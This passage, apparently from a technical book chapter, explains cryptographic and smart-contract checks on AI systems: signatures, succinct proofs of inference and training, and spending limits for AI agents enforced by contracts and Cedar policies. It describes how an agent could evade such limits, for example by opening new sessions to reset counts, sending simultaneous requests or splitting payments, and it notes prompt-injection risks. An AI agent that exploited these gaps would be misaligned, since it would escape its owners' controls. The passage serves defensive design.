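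Most of the 12 flaws caused crashes or corrupted memory. One is more relevant here because, according to TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem*, it silently cut off data during signing with ML-DSA. OpenSSL's advisory says a command-line tool processed only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and reported success. A signature made with it on a multi-gigabyte AI model would have left nearly all of the model unprotected, even though ML-DSA itself worked correctly.

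*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven more bugs, in an experimental library from Cloudflare. The worst came from rounding in code that lets several people share an RSA key. Chaliasos and Pham have a commercial interest in the findings because they sell the tool that found the bugs, but Cloudflare has fixed all seven. Developers can usually repair such bugs with an update, whereas replacing a broken scheme across the internet may take a decade. Machine-checked proofs like CryptoProver's can rule out many coding errors, but only in the code they cover.

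### Stolen keys

Anyone who has the secret key can forge a signature without breaking the signature scheme. In 2023 a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign forged login tokens and read email at 22 organisations. One was the US State Department, whose staff noticed unusual activity in their logs. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained it.

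Microsoft fixed the problem by no longer accepting the stolen key. Rejecting a key also invalidates the honest signatures made with it, because a signature alone doesn't show whether the owner or the thief made it. An honest signature can still be accepted if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made before the theft.

Many organisations keep keys in hardware that is supposed never to release them. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that an attacker with physical access and specialised equipment could extract keys from many YubiKeys, small devices used to log in. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Switches to ML-KEM for Post-Quantum Cryptography Defense* (2024) reports that the flaw had apparently gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations. Owners can't update the devices' software, a restriction meant to keep attackers from changing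 it, so affected devices will always have the flaw.

### Signers who don't know what they are signing

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to approve each transfer from the wallet that held the ether, using keys held on separate devices. They approved this one, and every signature was valid.

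The thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and used that access to change the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. The wallet's program had no access to what the page had shown, so it carried out the transaction it received.

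The signers wrongly assumed that they could see what they were signing. Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest person or one stolen key, but it didn't help here because all the signers relied on the same web page. A better defence is for at least one signer to decode the transaction on a separate computer with different software, and to refuse to sign unless the digest computed there matches the one on the signing device.

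## Can a cryptographic proof show that a computation was done correctly?

A signature shows who sent an output, but not how they computed it. A company could charge for a large AI model, run a cheaper one and sign the answer. A user with the weights and enough hardware could repeat the computation, but most users have neither. They could instead ask for a *succinct proof*, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly or that a condition holds. Checking one takes far less work than repeating the computation.

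### From a computation to equations

Suppose a producer claims to know a number x with x³ + x + 5 = 35. The first step is to split the formula into single operations and name each intermediate result:

a = x · x
b = a · x
c = b + x
35 = c + 5

Each line is a constraint. The producer's list of values, called the witness, is x = 3, a = 9, b = 27, c = 30, and it satisfies all four constraints. The first three lines force c to equal x³ + x in any witness that passes. Cryptographers call this translation of a computation into constraints arithmetisation.

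Proof systems calculate in a finite field F, often the whole numbers modulo a prime p, where results wrap round. This can create unwanted solutions. If p = 47, then x = 24 also satisfies the constraints, because 24³ = 13,824 leaves a remainder of 6 and 6 + 24 + 5 = 35. In ordinary arithmetic the left side would be 13,853. A user who wants a solution in ordinary arithmetic must add a range check, which limits x to values small enough that nothing wraps round. Real systems use much larger primes but need range checks for the same reason.

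Writing constraints by hand for a long program would be slow and risky. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes proof virtual machines, usually called zkVMs, which can handle any program compiled to a standard set of machine instructions. The virtual machine runs the program, records the registers and memory at every step, and proves that the record satisfies a fixed system of constraints. For an addition instruction, one constraint requires the result to equal the sum of the inputs modulo 2^32. Field arithmetic wraps round at p rather than at 2^32, so to match ordinary hardware the system has to split numbers into bytes and check the range of each.

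### Checking a million equations at one point

A checker could test every constraint, but that would take about as long as the original computation. Polynomials offer a shortcut. Number the constraints from 1 to n, and let E be a polynomial whose value at i is the error in constraint i, meaning the difference between its two sides. All the constraints hold exactly when E is zero at 1, 2, …, n. That happens exactly when some polynomial Q satisfies

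E(X) = Q(X) · Z(X), where Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − n).

The producer commits to Q and to polynomials that encode the witness, often with a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random point r, gets the polynomials' values there, and tests whether E(r) = Q(r) · Z(r). Further checks confirm that these values match the commitments, the polynomials have the permitted degree, and a has the same value wherever it appears.

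One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. If the checker picks r at random from F, different polynomials therefore pass with probability at most

d/|F|.

For example, the polynomial X³ + X + 5 equals the constant 35 modulo 47 at exactly three points, 3, 20 and 24. A test at a random point would fail to tell the two apart with probability 3/47, or about 6%. For polynomials of degree about a million (2^20) over a field with 2^128 elements, the probability is at most 2^20/2^128 = 2^−108, or about 3 in 10^33.

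### Replacing the questions with a hash

The producer must commit to Q before learning r, because a producer who knew r could choose a false Q with the right value at r. In an *interactive proof*, the producer commits, the checker sends a random question, and the producer answers, often for many rounds. This works for one checker at a time, but anyone else would have to repeat the exchange with the producer or trust that the questions were random.

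In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing each question by hashing the messages exchanged so far. The producer still can't learn r before fixing the commitments, and altering a commitment changes r. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so any number of users can check the same file.

A dishonest producer can now retry in private, changing a commitment until r is convenient. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, bound the risk for a proof system from Google. If ε is the chance of cheating successfully in one round, a producer who computes T hashes of 256 bits each succeeds with probability at most

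T · ε + (9/2) · T²/2^256.

The second term covers attacks on the hash. With ε = 2^−108 and T = 2^60, the total is about 2^−48, or 1 in 280 trillion. Designers can make retries take more computation by requiring the solution to a small puzzle with each message. An honest producer solves one puzzle per round, while a cheating producer has to solve one for every attempt.

The hash must cover the whole exchange so far, including the statement being proved. If a designer leaves the statement out, a producer can fix the questions first and then choose a false statement that fits them. In *SoK*, a survey of flaws in succinct proof systems, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) attribute one group of these bugs, known as Frozen Heart, to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the systems.

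A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, a program without the witness must be able to produce imitation conversations that nobody can tell from real ones. Producers usually achieve this by mixing random values into the polynomials before committing to them. An AI company could then prove what its model computed without publishing the weights. Some systems with "zk" in their names are not zero-knowledge because their users only want short proofs.

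Most of these proofs are strictly called *arguments* because they are sound only against producers with limited computing power. A producer with unlimited power could find hash collisions and open a commitment differently after seeing r. Users also often need to know that the producer has a witness, not just that one exists. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the example of SHA-256, which must have collisions although nobody knows one.

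### Proving what a model computed

To prove that an AI model's inference was done correctly, a company first commits to the model's weights, as the audited insurance company did. It then proves that those weights produce a given output from a given input.

Proving is still much slower than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, an earlier system, which took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

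Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, or roughly 15 to 24 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens. zkLLM's time per parameter and token, on a model with 13 billion parameters, is 40 to 64 times higher. Some of the gain comes from a better graphics processor, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, although zkLLM does. But Sable proves the result exactly, including every rounding, while zkLLM approximates some functions.

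Models that use only some of their weights for each token are harder to prove efficiently than one would expect from the resources needed to run them. When Sable proves an inference by Qwen3-30B-A3B, it must commit to all 30.5 billion weights, although only about a tenth of them are active for any token. *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, uses 6 to 11 times fewer resources per active parameter on a much larger model of this kind, even with zero knowledge included, but for texts of only 1,024 tokens.

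*NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a model separately, which keeps every partial proof under 4 kilobytes. The time to prove attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, still grows with the model's width. The tests only went up to a width of 768, and large models are several times wider.

Proving only part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. The new protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, though the proof grows to 3.4 megabytes. One such check gives weaker assurance than a proof of the whole computation, because a producer who tampered only with values off the path would pass.

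Even a complete proof of inference shows only that a particular model produced a particular output. The number 2^89 − 1 is prime, but if a model answered that it is composite, the company could still produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer. It could do the same for biased advice or a harmful plan. The proof also does not show how the company trained the model.

### Proving how somebody trained a model

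Training is much harder to prove because it repeats similar calculations over enormous amounts of text. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a proof system for training on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. A proof covering 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. The producer must also commit to the weights, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. In models with just over a billion parameters, softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, took up more than half of the proving time.

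At 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens, one machine would need about 8,000 years to process a trillion tokens. For now, any practical scheme for a long training run has to check samples.

Balan and colleagues wanted proofs to cover the whole history of a model, from the source of its data through training and evaluation to its answers. Each proof would have to use the same committed data or weights that the previous one produced. They found partial solutions for most stages, but as of 2025 nobody had built the complete chain.

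### Rechecking a sample of the training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for checking training without succinct proofs of the training itself. The scheme is *optimistic*, meaning that it accepts the result by default and rechecks randomly chosen parts. The model's owner publishes the starting weights, the data and the training procedure. The provider, a company that trains the model for the owner, saves the model's state at regular intervals and commits to these records on a blockchain. After the commitment, a random draw selects which intervals to check, and a committee repeats the training for those. The provider is paid if every check passes and loses a deposit otherwise.

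Repeating the work doesn't give identical numbers, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round differently. Su and colleagues therefore compare gradients, the values that determine how each training step changes the weights. They measure how far gradients differ when honest people run the same training on different hardware, then reject results that differ by more than that.

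OVIG caught all the attacks in tests, including skipped data, lower precision and an adaptive attack designed to change chosen answers while staying within the permitted difference. Each of three earlier methods failed in at least one setting. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements, which is little compared with what a cryptographic proof adds. Honest training sometimes failed a check, but at most 1.1% of the time.

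The guarantee is weaker, though. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the committee checks 50. A provider who cheats in 100 of them escapes less than 0.5% of the time, but one who cheats in a single interval escapes 95% of the time. To make cheating once unprofitable, the deposit must be more than 19 times the provider's gain. A deposit does little to stop somebody who wants to plant a hidden behaviour for reasons other than money, and Su and colleagues explicitly assume that participants maximise their payoff.

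They also assume that most of the committee is honest, that someone measured the permitted differences honestly, and that the provider keeps its records available. Committee members may see the training data. The scheme doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's saved state or deviations too small to show in the gradients. A succinct proof doesn't need an honest majority, but its constraints must be correct.

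### Missing constraints

Suppose a programmer forgets the first constraint in the earlier example, a = x · x. An honest producer's software still computes a = 9, so nothing seems wrong. But a dishonest producer can now choose x = 5 and a = 5, so that b = 25, c = 30 and the last line gives 35. The cryptography works correctly, but the checker accepts x = 5, even though 5³ + 5 + 5 = 135, because these values satisfy the remaining constraints.

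This is by far the most common kind of flaw that Chaliasos and colleagues found. They collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly by professional auditors. Of these, 99 were in the constraints or the code around them, and 95 of the 99 came from constraints that permitted too much. In 32 of those 95 cases, programmers had translated ordinary logic into constraints incorrectly. In 25 they had left an input unrestricted, and in 14 they had computed a value without constraining it, as in the example. The survey covers only flaws that somebody found and published, so it can't show how many remain. At the time, nobody had publicly reported a malicious attack that exploited one of these flaws.

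Proof virtual machines spare most programmers from writing constraints, but a mistake in the machine affects every program that runs on it. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six of these machines and found eleven bugs in three of them. One of the bugs was in RISC Zero, which had already passed audits, and it earned a $50,000 bounty.

Wen and colleagues tested the same six machines with a tool that alters the recorded values at risky steps and checks whether the constraints still accept them. Ordinary tests miss these flaws because an honest run gives the right output. The tool found 14 new bugs in four of the machines, including some that would have allowed forged proofs. The same mistake had arisen independently in three machines, which let a program overwrite a register that the instruction set requires to always contain zero. Developers have fixed all 14 bugs.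 However, the tool found only 25 of the 37 known bugs that Wen and colleagues tested it on.

The proof also covers the machine code, not the source code that people read. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats compiler errors as a threat for this reason. If a compiler mistranslates a program, even a flawless virtual machine will prove that the mistranslated version ran correctly.

### Setups with a secret

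Some proof systems start with a setup that picks a secret random point s and publishes encoded powers of it. A commitment to a polynomial f is then an encoding of f(s), which takes a few dozen bytes. Two polynomials with the same value at s have the same commitment. This is harmless while s stays secret, but anyone who knows s can commit to one polynomial, open the commitment as another, and so forge proofs.

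Projects often run a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness, and the secret s stays unknown if at least one of them deletes their part. Systems that rely only on hash functions need no such secret, but their proofs are usually larger and slower to check.

A setup can also go wrong when everyone is honest. In 2018 developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the details of payments, learned that the setup for its original proof system had published values it should have omitted. Someone who exploited them could have created unlimited hidden currency. All Zcash was then worth about $1 billion. An upgrade replaced the proof system. Wen and colleagues point out that a checker cannot distinguish a forged proof from a real one, so such a theft could go unnoticed.

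### A program that knows its own questions

Even with the right constraints and no secret setup, a proof relies on the Fiat–Shamir hash to generate unpredictable questions. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the method secure if the hash behaves like a random function. Cryptographers later designed protocols that were secure under this assumption but failed with every real hash function. Most people ignored these examples because nobody would build such a protocol.

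In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a similar failure in a kind of proof system that people do use. It relies on GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer, from the output back to the input, asking random questions at each layer. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains that they designed a program that takes its own hash as a secret input. The program can then compute which questions the hash will produce and set its internal values to pass them. A producer can use it to prove a false output, whichever hash function the system uses.

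The researchers also showed how to hide this program inside a useful one. A program for grading homework, for example, would still give every student the right grade, but its owner could prove that a wrong set of answers had received full marks.

The attack works only if the producer chooses the program or persuades the user to accept an altered version of it, so a dishonest producer can't use it against an arbitrary program that the user wrote. The program must also be able to compute the Fiat–Shamir hash, and this requirement suggested the repairs.

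Before publishing, the researchers told Polyhedra, a company whose Expander software used this kind of proof. Polyhedra quickly released a patch that followed their suggestion. A month later, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another repair. Both repairs require the hash to be more complex than the program being proved, so that the program is too simple to compute it. Longfellow, the Google system that Cascudo and colleagues reviewed, also proves only one specialised computation, and it makes the hash slower by adding a long string of zeros to the input. These defences are harder to apply to a virtual machine that must prove any program a user gives it.

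Cryptographers disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University was more worried about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* described the result as still "highly contrived" and predicted no practical attacks from it. Ran Canetti of Boston University called it "probably a pretty serious attack", because programmers often modify code for new systems and an attacker might slip in a malicious version. Yogev thought somebody could use it to steal money.

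Thaler's view seems right if the user wrote the program and it is short. Canetti's concern applies directly if an untrusted AI system supplies both a long program and the proof that it ran correctly. Rothblum warned that blocking this attack doesn't rule out another.

### Checking the proof systems in Lean

Testing can find a missing constraint only if somebody tries the right false witness, whereas a proof in Lean can cover every possible witness. For the small example, the theorem would be that any x, a, b and c satisfying the four constraints also satisfy x³ + x + 5 = 35. If a programmer removed a = x · x, the theorem would become false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

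*Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean*, from Verified zkEVM, describes ArkLib, a Lean library for the protocols behind succinct proofs. ArkLib includes a general theorem about the random check. If two different objects can give the same answer to at most d of the possible questions, one random question fails to distinguish them with probability at most d divided by the number of questions.

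Other projects deal with particular circuits, which are networks of constraints. zkSecurity's list includes a competition for the most efficient circuits, in which every entry needs a Lean proof of correctness. It also includes work on the soundness of Halo2, a proof system from the developers of Zcash, and a proof about a component that adds 32-bit numbers in another system, Plonky2. The Plonky2 theorems are about constraints exported from the Rust code. The hardest part was an unstated limit on the size of a carry, which the code relied on.

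These proofs don't yet cover a whole deployed system. Full coverage would require showing that the constraints match the instruction set, that the protocol is sound, and that the software follows the protocol. A Lean proof that treats the hash as a random function would also not rule out the 2025 attack, which works only because real hash functions are programs that other programs can run.

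## How does an unchangeable policy contract decide what to allow?

A policy contract can prevent an action because it controls what is at stake, usually money, so a payment it rejects doesn't happen. Valid proofs and signatures don't stop anyone from acting without them.

### A program with an address

A smart contract is a program with its own address on a blockchain. On Ethereum, the blockchain best known for smart contracts, each contract has code, storage and a balance. The code consists of instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simple computer defined entirely by rules that any real computer can simulate. The storage holds data the program needs to keep between requests, such as a running total.

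A contract runs only when somebody calls it. The caller signs a transaction that contains the contract's address, the function to run, its inputs, and a serial number that prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction twice. The caller also pays for each instruction in units called gas, and the program stops if the gas runs out. Validators, who have deposited ether as security, arrange transactions in blocks. Every full node, a computer that keeps and checks its own copy of the ledger, then runs the transactions in the order the validators chose. The EVM's rules are deterministic, so all correct nodes compute the same stored values. Each block includes a digest of those values, and a node rejects the block if its own digest differs.

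If a condition in the program fails, the transaction reverts. The EVM undoes every change the transaction made, including changes to other contracts, and the caller loses only the fee. (A contract that calls another one can also catch the failure and carry on, in which case the EVM undoes only the inner call.)

### An allowance for an AI agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent an allowance of at most 100 tokens a day, payable only to recipients A and B. A contract holds the tokens, and its storage contains the current date and *spent*, the amount paid so far that day. When it receives a request to pay v tokens to recipient r, it runs these steps:

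1. Check that the request came from the agent's address.
2. Check that r is A or B.
3. If a new day has begun, set *spent* to 0.
4. Check that *spent* + v is at most 100.
5. Add v to *spent*.
6. Call the token's own contract to transfer v tokens to r, and check that the transfer succeeded.

A failure at any step reverts the transaction. If the transfer fails in step 6, for example, the addition in step 5 disappears too, so the agent doesn't lose part of its allowance to a payment that never happened. Here are three requests on the same day:

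| Request | Recipient on the list? | Total if paid | Result | *spent* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to A | Yes | 0 + 60 = 60 | Pays | 60 |
| 50 to B | Yes | 60 + 50 = 110 | Reverts | 60 |
| 40 to C | No | 60 + 40 = 100 | Reverts | 60 |

The third request would have brought the total to exactly 100, so it was refused only because of its recipient. The agent can still pay 40 to B that day. Explaining why C needs the money would not change the decision, because the function has no input for an explanation.

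In the notation C(S, x, e), x is the request, e is the agent's signature, and S is the policy together with the stored total. Because S includes the stored total, the verdict depends on when the request arrives, unlike the verdict on a Lean proof. If the agent had asked to pay 50 to B first thing in the morning, the contract would have made the payment.

### Ways to change an unchangeable contract

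No transaction can rewrite a deployed contract's code. Until 2024, some contracts could delete themselves and be replaced by different code at the same address, but an Ethereum upgrade made this impossible in nearly all cases. Fixed code can still give someone the power to change how the contract behaves.

The simplest way to change what the contract allows is with an administrator key. If the contract stores the limit and the list as data and has functions that let its owner change them, whoever holds the owner's key can raise the limit from 100 to a million or add C to the list.

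A proxy keeps the money and the stored values at one address but runs code from another. The code's address is itself a stored value, so anyone with permission to change it can replace the whole program. USDC, a widely used dollar token, works this way, so a spending limit in USDC also relies on the token's issuer.

Other contracts accept changes that pass a vote, usually with one vote per token. Many delay an approved change by a few days so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money, but anyone who gathers enough votes can still change the contract as an administrator could. Finally, the people who run Ethereum's nodes can install software with different rules, as most of them did in 2016 to recover money taken from a faulty contract.

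If only the company can change the allowance, the contract is still a fixed authority for the agent. To be sure of staying on the list, supplier B would need to look for every one of these powers. Without any of them, though, nobody can ever move the tokens if the agent loses its key, or update the list if B changes its address.

### What would have to fail for C to be paid

| The decision relies on | How 40 tokens could reach C |
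|---|---|
| Consensus | Nodes accept a block that breaks the rules |
| Virtual machine | Node software runs the recipient check incorrectly |
| Compiler | The compiler translates the recipient check incorrectly |
| Key custody | Somebody with an administrator's key adds C to the list |
| Outside data | No effect here, but a false price could defeat a limit set in dollars |
| Control of every route | The agent can move the tokens without calling the contract |

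Dishonest validators can't make a full node accept a payment that the contract forbids. Even if all of them signed a block in which C received the money, the node would run the transaction, get a different result and reject the block. People who rely on somebody else's node don't have this protection. Validators can also delay or reorder transactions, so if the company tries to cancel the agent's allowance, they could let the agent spend the rest of it first.

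Researchers have written formal models of the Ethereum virtual machine (EVM), which they can use to prove theorems about a contract's compiled code. Ashley Card and Diego Marmsoler tested one in Isabelle on 25,000 cases from Ethereum's official test suite. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) announced another in Lean, for a version of Ethereum called Cancun, which two upgrades had already superseded. A related Lean library in the Reservoir package index contains a proof that WETH, a contract that issues tokens in exchange for ether, stays solvent. The proof uses two axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. One is that the EVM's built-in functions don't change account records, and the other relies on the collision resistance of Ethereum's hash function. The models don't prove that the software on real nodes behaves the same way.

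A compiler translates a contract's source code, usually written in Solidity, into the version that nodes run. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a project to build a verified Solidity compiler in Lean with AI systems and untrusted contributors. The project's first tasks include defining exactly what Solidity code means, so a finished compiler is some way off.

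Someone who steals the agent's key can't pay C either. They can send up to 100 tokens a day to A or B, which is a nuisance but of little use to anyone else.

Outside data is a problem because a contract can't look anything up. Every node has to get the same result, so somebody must post the data in a transaction first. Suppose the limit is $100 worth of ether a day and the true price of ether is $2,000. If the data feed reports $20, the contract will allow 5 ether, worth $10,000.

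Since May 2025, an ordinary Ethereum account, controlled by a single key, has been able to adopt a contract's code without moving its funds. But the original key can still sign a direct transfer to anybody or remove the code. The contract's code therefore can't limit an agent that holds that key, so the owner must keep it and give the agent a different one.

### Permissions in wallets

Users don't have to write such a contract themselves. ERC-7710, a proposed Ethereum standard for delegated permissions, lists AI agents among its intended users. The account's owner signs a delegation once. To act, the agent presents the delegation and the action to a contract called a delegation manager. The manager checks that the delegation covers the action, then calls the owner's account to carry it out. If the agent submits several actions together, either all of them succeed or none does.

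The owner can revoke a delegation, so the proposal warns applications not to assume that a permission they once received still works. They should simulate each request first, but the permission can still lapse between the simulation and the real transaction.

ERC-7710 standardises the call but not the limits. Each delegation manager has its own format for permissions, and the owner's account relies on the manager to interpret them correctly. Compatibility with ERC-7710 therefore does not determine how strict a limit is or whether the manager enforces it properly.

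A companion proposal, *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), defines the message an application sends to request a permission. The message contains the type of permission, such as an allowance, and any further rules. The draft defines only one such rule, an expiry date, so the list of recipients in the example above would need a rule from elsewhere. It also leaves enforcement to the wallet. According to the draft, users must ultimately trust their wallet software.

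An application also can't assume the wallet granted what it requested. In the draft's sample exchange, the application requests an allowance that the wallet isn't allowed to adjust, but the wallet's reply grants 65,536 times as much. The mismatch is presumably an error in the example, but an application that never reads the reply would also miss a real one.

The wallet MetaMask has implemented both proposals. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* gives the example of an application that may spend up to 10 USDC, a limit that resets each day. MetaMask says the feature requires version 13.23.0 or later.

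### Payments and identities

Other limits for agents don't depend on a blockchain. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Its first version supports ordinary credit and debit cards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the request, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check and signs an "open mandate" that lists the conditions. When the agent finds tickets that qualify, it closes the mandate, limiting it to that purchase. A merchant who finds the conditions too vague can require the user to come back and confirm.

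The companies involved check these mandates. The provider of the card details verifies that the agent may use them, and the merchant's payment processor verifies that the details may be used for this purchase. If their software failed to check the limit, a $1,500 payment could go through, whereas a contract's limit doesn't depend on any one company's software. But the signed mandates give the user evidence for a dispute, and card payments are much easier to reverse than blockchain payments.

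AP2 also requires a "trusted surface", a screen that accurately shows users what they are about to sign. Bybit's signers didn't have one, but their signatures were still valid, and a mandate signed on a compromised screen would be too.

The identity standard *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries on Ethereum, for agents' identities, their reputations and checks of their work. An entry can help someone decide which agent to hire, but it doesn't limit what the agent can spend afterwards.

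### Cedar, a policy engine off the blockchain

A company that runs its own agents may not need an unchangeable policy contract. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, places a gateway between an agent and its tools, where a policy engine allows or blocks each call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, because it can't reliably distinguish instructions from data and an attacker can hide commands in what it reads.

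Companies write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language. A rule for the agent's payments might be:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay", resource)
when {
  ["A", "B"].contains(context.input.recipient) &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, and denies everything else. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how Amazon checked that the engine works this way. Amazon wrote a 1,673-line model of the engine in Lean and proved that "forbid" always overrides "permit", that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that evaluation always ends.

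Amazon's customers use a different program from the model, written in Rust and more than nine times as long. Disselkoen and colleagues compare the two by running both on millions of random policies and requests and looking for disagreements. The proofs led to the discovery of four bugs, and testing found another 21. The evidence that the product matches the model therefore comes from tests rather than a theorem, and the parser that reads the text of a policy has no model.

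Cedar ignores any rule that causes a type error, perhaps because of a misspelt attribute name. Ignoring a "permit" rule is safe, but ignoring a "forbid" rule lifts a prohibition, which could surprise an administrator. A validator catches these errors in advance, and the Lean proofs show that a policy it accepts will never cause one, as long as requests have the declared format.

Cedar has no loops, which makes its policies much easier to analyse than ordinary programs. *Cedar* (2024) describes a verified translation from policies into logical formulas, which an automatic solver can use to check whether a new policy allows anything the old one blocked. In an example from AWS, an administrator adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now qualifies for the discount, even though the change makes the rule look stricter.

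Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the rule above would let the agent pay 60 to A and then 50 to B. Enforcing a limit on the daily total requires Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that Amazon released in summer 2026. Dogwood rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on such rules.

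InfoQ also describes an easy mistake with running totals, which is to count only completed payments. If the cap is $5,000 and an agent sends three $2,000 requests at the same moment, no payment has completed yet, so the rule allows all three. A rule that counts requests would block the third. Simultaneous requests don't cause this problem in the contract, because every node runs transactions one after another.

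AgentCore's history also covers only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. If the agent can choose the identifier, it can spend 100 tokens, open another session and spend 100 more. The contract keeps one total for the whole account.

Dogwood can make a decision depend again on a judgment that can be swayed. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can use a score from an outside service that estimates, for example, whether a request contains an attack, and the agent may be able to influence that score.

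Access control, rather than consensus, keeps these policies fixed. Whoever administers the company's account can rewrite a policy or switch it to a mode that only logs what it would have decided, and an outsider would have to trust the company's assurance that nobody had. The engine also checks only calls that pass through the gateway. For a company that limits its own agents, this is usually good enough and much faster than a blockchain. Cedar's Rust program took a median of 10 microseconds per decision in testing, while Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. A blockchain is worth using mainly when the people who rely on a limit don't trust whoever would administer it.

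### A proof checker inside a contract

A contract can also check proofs. The program evmlean is a Lean kernel written in Solidity, so every node that ran it would check the proof for itself. The Lean Kernel Arena reports these results for version 0.5.0:

| Tests | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 invalid proofs | 86 | 0 | 11 |
| 150 valid proofs | 106 | 0 | 44 |

Evmlean rejects the test based on the Collatz bug in 12.5 seconds. Most of the unanswered tests exceeded its resource limits. It gives no verdict on Mathlib or even the opening part of Lean's core library, so for now it can handle only small, self-contained proofs.

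The contract is still too large to deploy on Ethereum itself. Its compiled code takes 61.6 kilobytes, about two and a half times the present limit. Its developers sized it for a 64-kilobyte limit that Ethereum may adopt in a future upgrade called Glamsterdam. For now, it needs a test network or a secondary blockchain with a higher limit.

Running a kernel as a contract makes bugs harder to fix. Lean's developers could fix the Collatz bug with a new release. If somebody found a similar bug in an immutable copy of evmlean, nobody could fix that copy, and any contract that relied on it would go on accepting false theorems. A proxy would allow a fix, but whoever controlled the proxy could also decide what counts as a proof.

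## How can an action satisfy the policy and defeat its purpose?

A policy contract can fail in two ways. It can fail to enforce its rule, usually because of a programming mistake, or it can enforce the rule exactly, but the rule permits something the people who wrote it didn't want.

The agent's allowance could have either an enforcement failure or a rule failure. If the programmer leaves out the check on recipients, the agent can pay C although the company's policy forbids it. An attempt to prove that the code follows the policy would expose this enforcement failure. A rule failure could occur if the company's policy is "at most 100 tokens per payment" and the contract holds 10,000 tokens. The agent can't send 101 tokens in one payment, but it can send 100 tokens a hundred times, even within a single transaction, and so empty the contract. A proof that the code enforces the limit would still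 succeed, just as badSort's output really was in order.

A policy that limits each payment to L tokens still lets an agent move nL tokens in n payments, so only the balance limits the total. A daily limit is better, but if it is 100 tokens and the count resets at midnight, the agent can pay 100 just before midnight and 100 just after, moving 200 tokens within minutes. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but the contract would have to store the time of each recent payment.

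Telling the two failures apart requires a statement of the rule outside the code. If the code is the only statement of the rule, whatever it allows is permitted, and an enforcement failure is impossible by definition. Some Ethereum users held this view in 2016, under the slogan "code is law", after somebody took more than a quarter of the money in The DAO.

### The DAO and the fork that undid the theft

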